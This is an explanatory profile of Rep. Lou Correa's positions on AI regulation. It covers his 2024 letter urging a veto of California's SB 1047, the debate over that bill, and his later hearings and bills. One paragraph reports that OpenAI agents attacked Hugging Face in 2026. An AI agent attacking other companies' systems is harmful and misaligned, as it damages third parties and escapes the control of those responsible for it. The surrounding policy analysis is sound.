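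Many Blue Dogs in 2023 represented districts that had voted for Trump, and they needed some of his supporters to win. Correa's district, by contrast, has voted against Trump three times, so he could be a more conventional Democrat and still win. His moderation looks more like a preference, though not one that hurts him politically. If another Democrat reaches the November ballot against him, as Nguyen did, Republicans and independents will again have to choose between the two.

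In June 2025, Correa was one of four Democrats who did not vote on a Republican package of $9 billion in spending cuts, which passed the closely divided House by two votes. His surgery kept him from the Hegseth impeachment vote, which was also close.

Each Democrat's vote will matter less from January, when the party will have at least 260 seats. Democrats can then lose 42 of their own votes and still pass a bill without Republican help. Ten Blue Dogs could not block a bill by themselves, so Correa will rarely be in the position he held in the State Senate in 2009.

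## What has he said and done about artificial intelligence?

Correa's best-documented action on artificial intelligence is an August 2024 letter in which he and seven other House Democrats from California asked Governor Gavin Newsom to veto SB 1047. The state bill, by Scott Wiener, a Democratic state senator from San Francisco, dealt with the safety of the largest AI models. Correa has since talked about AI at a House hearing and sponsored a bill on border technology. He has given few details about how he thinks the government should regulate the companies that build AI models.

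### What SB 1047 would have done

Wiener amended the bill heavily in mid-August 2024. The amended version covered models that took more than 10^26 (a hundred trillion trillion) computing operations and more than $100 million to train. Wiener's office said such models would be substantially more powerful than any that then existed, according to Government Technology's *Members of U.S. Congress Urge Veto of California AI Bill*.

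A developer would have had to write a safety and security protocol before training began, and be able to shut the model down. Before release, it would have had to assess the model's risks, add reasonable safeguards and submit to an outside audit. It would not have been allowed to release a model that posed an unreasonable risk of catastrophic harm, according to a California State Assembly committee analysis. Such harm included mass casualties from a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, and cyberattacks on critical infrastructure that killed many people or did at least $500 million in damage.

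The state attorney general could sue developers who broke the rules. The August amendments limited this power to cases where harm had already happened or was imminent. Wiener also dropped the threat of perjury charges against developers who wrongly certified a model as safe, and moved the planned oversight body into an existing state agency.

Several of these changes came from Anthropic, a San Francisco company that builds large AI models. On August 21, Anthropic (2024) told Newsom that the benefits of the new version "likely outweigh its costs", but said it was not certain.

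### The letter to Newsom

Zoe Lofgren, the senior Democrat on the House Science Committee, led the opposition from Congress. She wrote to Wiener on her own on August 7, then to Newsom with seven colleagues on August 15. Roll Call's *Members of Congress pushed back on California’s AI bill* lists the seven as Correa, Anna Eshoo, Ro Khanna, Scott Peters, Tony Cárdenas, Ami Bera and Nanette Barragán. Correa was not on the Science Committee, but he served with Lofgren on Judiciary.

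The eight wrote before the Assembly's committee approved the amendments, so Correa signed a criticism of an earlier, stricter bill. Lofgren and Eshoo (2024) acknowledged the changes in a second letter on August 19, which only they signed, but said the Legislature should still reject the bill. Correa does not appear to have commented on SB 1047 individually. His signature is good evidence that in mid-August he wanted a veto, but not of which arguments persuaded him or what he thought of the final bill.

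Encode Justice, a youth advocacy group that co-sponsored SB 1047, gave the fullest reply. In *Setting the Record Straight*, Sunny Gandhi addressed Correa and the other signers by name and went through their objections.

The signers wrote that methods for understanding and reducing AI risks were "still in their infancy". They also objected that the bill would hold developers to federal guidance that did not yet exist, from the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). Gandhi answered that the bill did not require developers to follow NIST, which had published draft guidance on the subject in July. The bill asked only for "reasonable care", and leading developers had already promised the White House that they would do much of the relevant testing.

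Gandhi has the stronger argument. Reasonable care is the ordinary test in negligence cases, and it depends on what is known at the time. A developer has to do what a careful developer would do then, which does not include running tests that have yet to be invented. The signers still had a point about uncertainty, because companies would not know exactly what counted as reasonable until a court ruled on it.

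**Extreme risks.** The signers called SB 1047 "skewed toward addressing extreme misuse scenarios and hypothetical existential risks". They thought it neglected existing harms, such as misinformation and sexual deepfakes made without consent. Gandhi agreed that the bill did nothing about those harms, and said California needed other laws for them. Newsom signed 17 other AI measures that year, including some on deepfakes and the labeling of AI content, so SB 1047's failure to address those harms was a weak reason to veto it.

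It is harder to say whether the catastrophic risks were serious enough to justify the bill. A week before the letter, four professors who supported SB 1047, two of them winners of computer science's Turing Award, had called the risks "probable and significant" and said some could emerge within years. They added in *Letter to CA state leadership from Professors Bengio, Hinton, Lessig, & Russell* (2024) that if the dangers really were science fiction, companies should not mind being accountable for them. But a company has to pay for tests and audits whether or not a catastrophe ever comes.

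But events have supported their forecast more than the description of the risks as "hypothetical". In 2026 OpenAI's agents, AI systems that carry out tasks on their own, attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. A bipartisan group in the House described recent incidents as "warning shots", according to *Trahan, Beyer Lead Bipartisan Push for House Leaders to Act Immediately* (2026), from Rep. Lori Trahan's office. The attack was smaller than the catastrophes SB 1047 addressed, but it was the kind of event the bill's supporters had in mind.

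The signers also thought the government could better prevent AI-assisted biological or chemical attacks by imposing federal controls on the physical tools needed to make the weapons. Such controls would help no matter how an attacker had learned to make the weapons. They would do nothing about cyberattacks, which need no laboratory. A government can adopt these controls and also test AI models.

**Open models.** Some companies publish their models so that anyone can download and modify them. The signers said it was unreasonable to expect developers to fully control what others did with their products, and that trying to could invade users' privacy. They feared that developers would stop publishing the models that small companies and researchers rely on.

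Gandhi replied that the duty to shut a model down applied only while the developer still controlled it. Responsibility would also pass to anyone who spent more than $10 million on fine-tuning, which means training an existing model further. For example, if one company publishes a model it spent $150 million on and a second company spends $12 million retraining it, the second company becomes responsible for the retrained model's safety. But if someone spends $50,000 removing the safeguards, the original developer remains responsible for having taken reasonable care. The signers' objection therefore still applies to cheap modifications, which are more worrying because an attacker is unlikely to have $10 million to spend. Supporters could answer that this is why a developer should check how easily others can remove the safeguards before it publishes a model it cannot recall.

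The signers warned that companies might incorporate elsewhere or keep their models out of California. Gandhi and the professors pointed out that the bill applied to any developer doing business in the state, so moving a company's headquarters would not exempt it. They thought it absurd to expect large companies to leave the world's fifth-largest economy over safety tests.

This answers the first worry but not fully the second, because a company can stay in a market and still withhold a product from it. In her August 7 letter (House Science Committee Democrats, 2024), Lofgren cited Meta's decision not to release some advanced models in Europe because of the rules there. But one company's choice in Europe is weak evidence of what AI companies would do in California, where many of them are based.

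The signers opposed parts of SB 1047 but supported CalCompute, a proposed public computing cluster for researchers and startups, and the bill's protections for whistleblowers at AI companies. After the veto, the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation asked them to lead on similar whistleblower protections in federal law, MacKenzie reported in *ARI Urges California Members to Lead on AI Following SB 1047 Veto*.

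### The veto and SB 53

Both houses of the Legislature passed SB 1047 easily, but Newsom vetoed it on September 29, 2024. In his message, Newsom (2024) asked whether rules should depend on a model's cost and computing power or on "the system's actual risks". He complained that the bill did not account for whether a system was used in a high-risk setting, for critical decisions or with sensitive data, yet applied strict standards to a large model's "most basic functions".

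The signers had mainly said that the bill addressed the wrong harms with unproven methods, whereas Newsom thought it targeted the wrong systems. His alternative has its own difficulty, since the developer of a general-purpose model cannot foresee all its uses. Someone could ask for help with a weapon from the same chatbot that other people use for homework.

Newsom shared the signers' concern for the state's industry, noting that 32 of the world's 50 leading AI companies were in California. But Google, Mozilla and others had also opposed the bill, so it is hard to tell how much the eight Democrats influenced him. Wiener said the veto left companies building extremely powerful technology with "no binding restrictions from U.S. policymakers". Lofgren praised the decision and said the federal government should handle the issue, according to House Science Committee Democrats' *Ranking Member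 Lofgren Commends Governor Newsom for Veto* (2024).

Exactly a year later, Newsom signed SB 53, which requires the largest AI companies to disclose how they manage safety risks and protects employees who report dangers. It leaves out SB 1047's requirement that developers build in a way to shut a model down, and its ban on releasing models that pose an unreasonable risk of catastrophe.

### Correa's own remarks

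Correa explained his views more fully on April 2, 2025, at his antitrust subcommittee's hearing on competition in AI. He welcomed the technology's uses in medicine and manufacturing. He said the country needed "guardrails that don't harm innovation or harm American firms", but did not say what they should be. The transcript appears in the House Judiciary Committee's *Artificial Intelligence* (2025).

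His main concern was China. He said the American lead had shrunk from a couple of years to perhaps two months or a couple of weeks, and that the United States must not lose the race. Republicans at the hearing cited the same concern to argue for light regulation. Correa partly agreed, saying that overregulation and misplaced antitrust enforcement could harm American AI companies. That fits his 2022 vote against more money for merger reviews.

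But he spent most of his five minutes on three Trump administration policies that he thought would do more damage: cuts to university research, treatment of immigrants that would scare away students and founders, and tariffs that unsettled markets. He asked two witnesses, Neil Chilson of the Abundance Institute and Joseph Coniglio of the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, whether university research had played an enormous role in developing AI. Both said yes. When he asked whether cutting funding for that research would hurt the country, Coniglio said the funding was important, while Chilson said he was "honestly not sure".

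Chilson explained a few minutes later that he did not want the United States to copy China's top-down model of investment. His worry about state planning is reasonable, but it doesn't answer Correa's question. The government can pay for university research without directing the industry, and Chilson had just credited 40 years of such research with helping to create AI.

On immigration, Correa showed a chart of leading AI companies with immigrant founders and entered into the record a Forbes article that gave the share of such companies as 65%. Both witnesses agreed that immigrants had played a huge role. The figure supports his claim about the past but doesn't show how many people the new policies would keep away. Immigration is Correa's oldest political subject, and at this hearing about technology he was more specific about it than about AI.

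The other Democrats who spoke talked instead about rent-setting algorithms, workplace surveillance and government data in the hands of Elon Musk, and several questioned Alvaro Bedoya, a member of the Federal Trade Commission whom Trump had tried to fire. At the hearing, Correa questioned only Chilson and Coniglio, though he later sent written questions to all four witnesses.

### The border technology bill

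Correa's Emerging Innovative Border Technologies Act (H.R. 993) would require the Department of Homeland Security to send Congress a plan within 180 days for adopting new technologies, including AI, in border security. It would also authorize Customs and Border Protection to maintain innovation teams that find commercial products and adapt them to the agency's work. The House passed the bill in March 2025 and sent it to the Senate.

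H.R. 993 concerns what a federal agency buys and uses, while SB 1047 concerned what developers must do before they release a model, so a legislator could consistently support both or oppose both. H.R. 993 is more in tension with Correa's 2026 criticism of CBP, because better surveillance tools would make an agency more effective at whatever its leaders told it to do.

### State laws and federal bills

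In 2025 Congress debated preemption, in which a federal law overrides state laws. House Republicans put a ten-year ban on enforcing state and local AI regulations into H.R. 1, their large tax and spending bill. Opponents said the ban would cancel existing protections without replacing them with federal ones. A group of California members made this argument in *Matsui Leads CA Colleagues in Opposing AI Moratorium in Reconciliation Bill* (Office of Rep. Doris Matsui, 2025). Supporters replied that companies could not work under 50 different sets of rules. The Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the ban. Correa did not vote for H.R. 1, but neither did any other Democrat, and the bill was mostly about other things.

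On September 18, 2025, Correa asked to join a hearing on state AI laws held by a Judiciary subcommittee he did not belong to. The chair agreed but said he could ask questions only if a member gave him time, according to the House Judiciary Committee's *AI at a Crossroads* (2026). His attendance does not show which side he favored.

That November about 80 House Democrats wrote to congressional leaders to oppose a renewed attempt at preemption. Correa's name does not appear on the letter, which the Office of Rep. Doris Matsui (2025) released. Six of the eight House members who had asked Newsom to veto SB 1047 were still in the House. Of those six, Khanna and Bera signed the new letter, while Lofgren, Peters, Barragán and Correa did not.

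Correa's 2024 signature does not show that he supports preemption, because a member can oppose one state AI bill and still defend the states' right to pass others, as Khanna and Bera did. His absence from the November letter does not show it either, since members fail to sign letters for many reasons. Lofgren and Eshoo argued in their second letter on SB 1047 that the state should defer to Congress on the subject, but Correa did not sign that letter.

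Gandhi told the eight signers in 2024 that if they thought states should stay out of AI safety, they should write a federal law. In July 2026 two other members, Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, and Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, introduced a federal bill, the FRONTIER Act. It would require the companies that build the most powerful AI systems to disclose risks, undergo independent safety reviews and report dangerous incidents to the government. Correa does not appear to have taken a public position on it.

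On September 16, 2026, after the attack on Hugging Face, Rep. Don Beyer of Virginia and Rep. Lori Trahan led a letter urging House leaders to pass AI legislation quickly. Trahan's office named all ten signers, and Correa was not one of them. Because so few people signed, his absence is weak evidence of his views.
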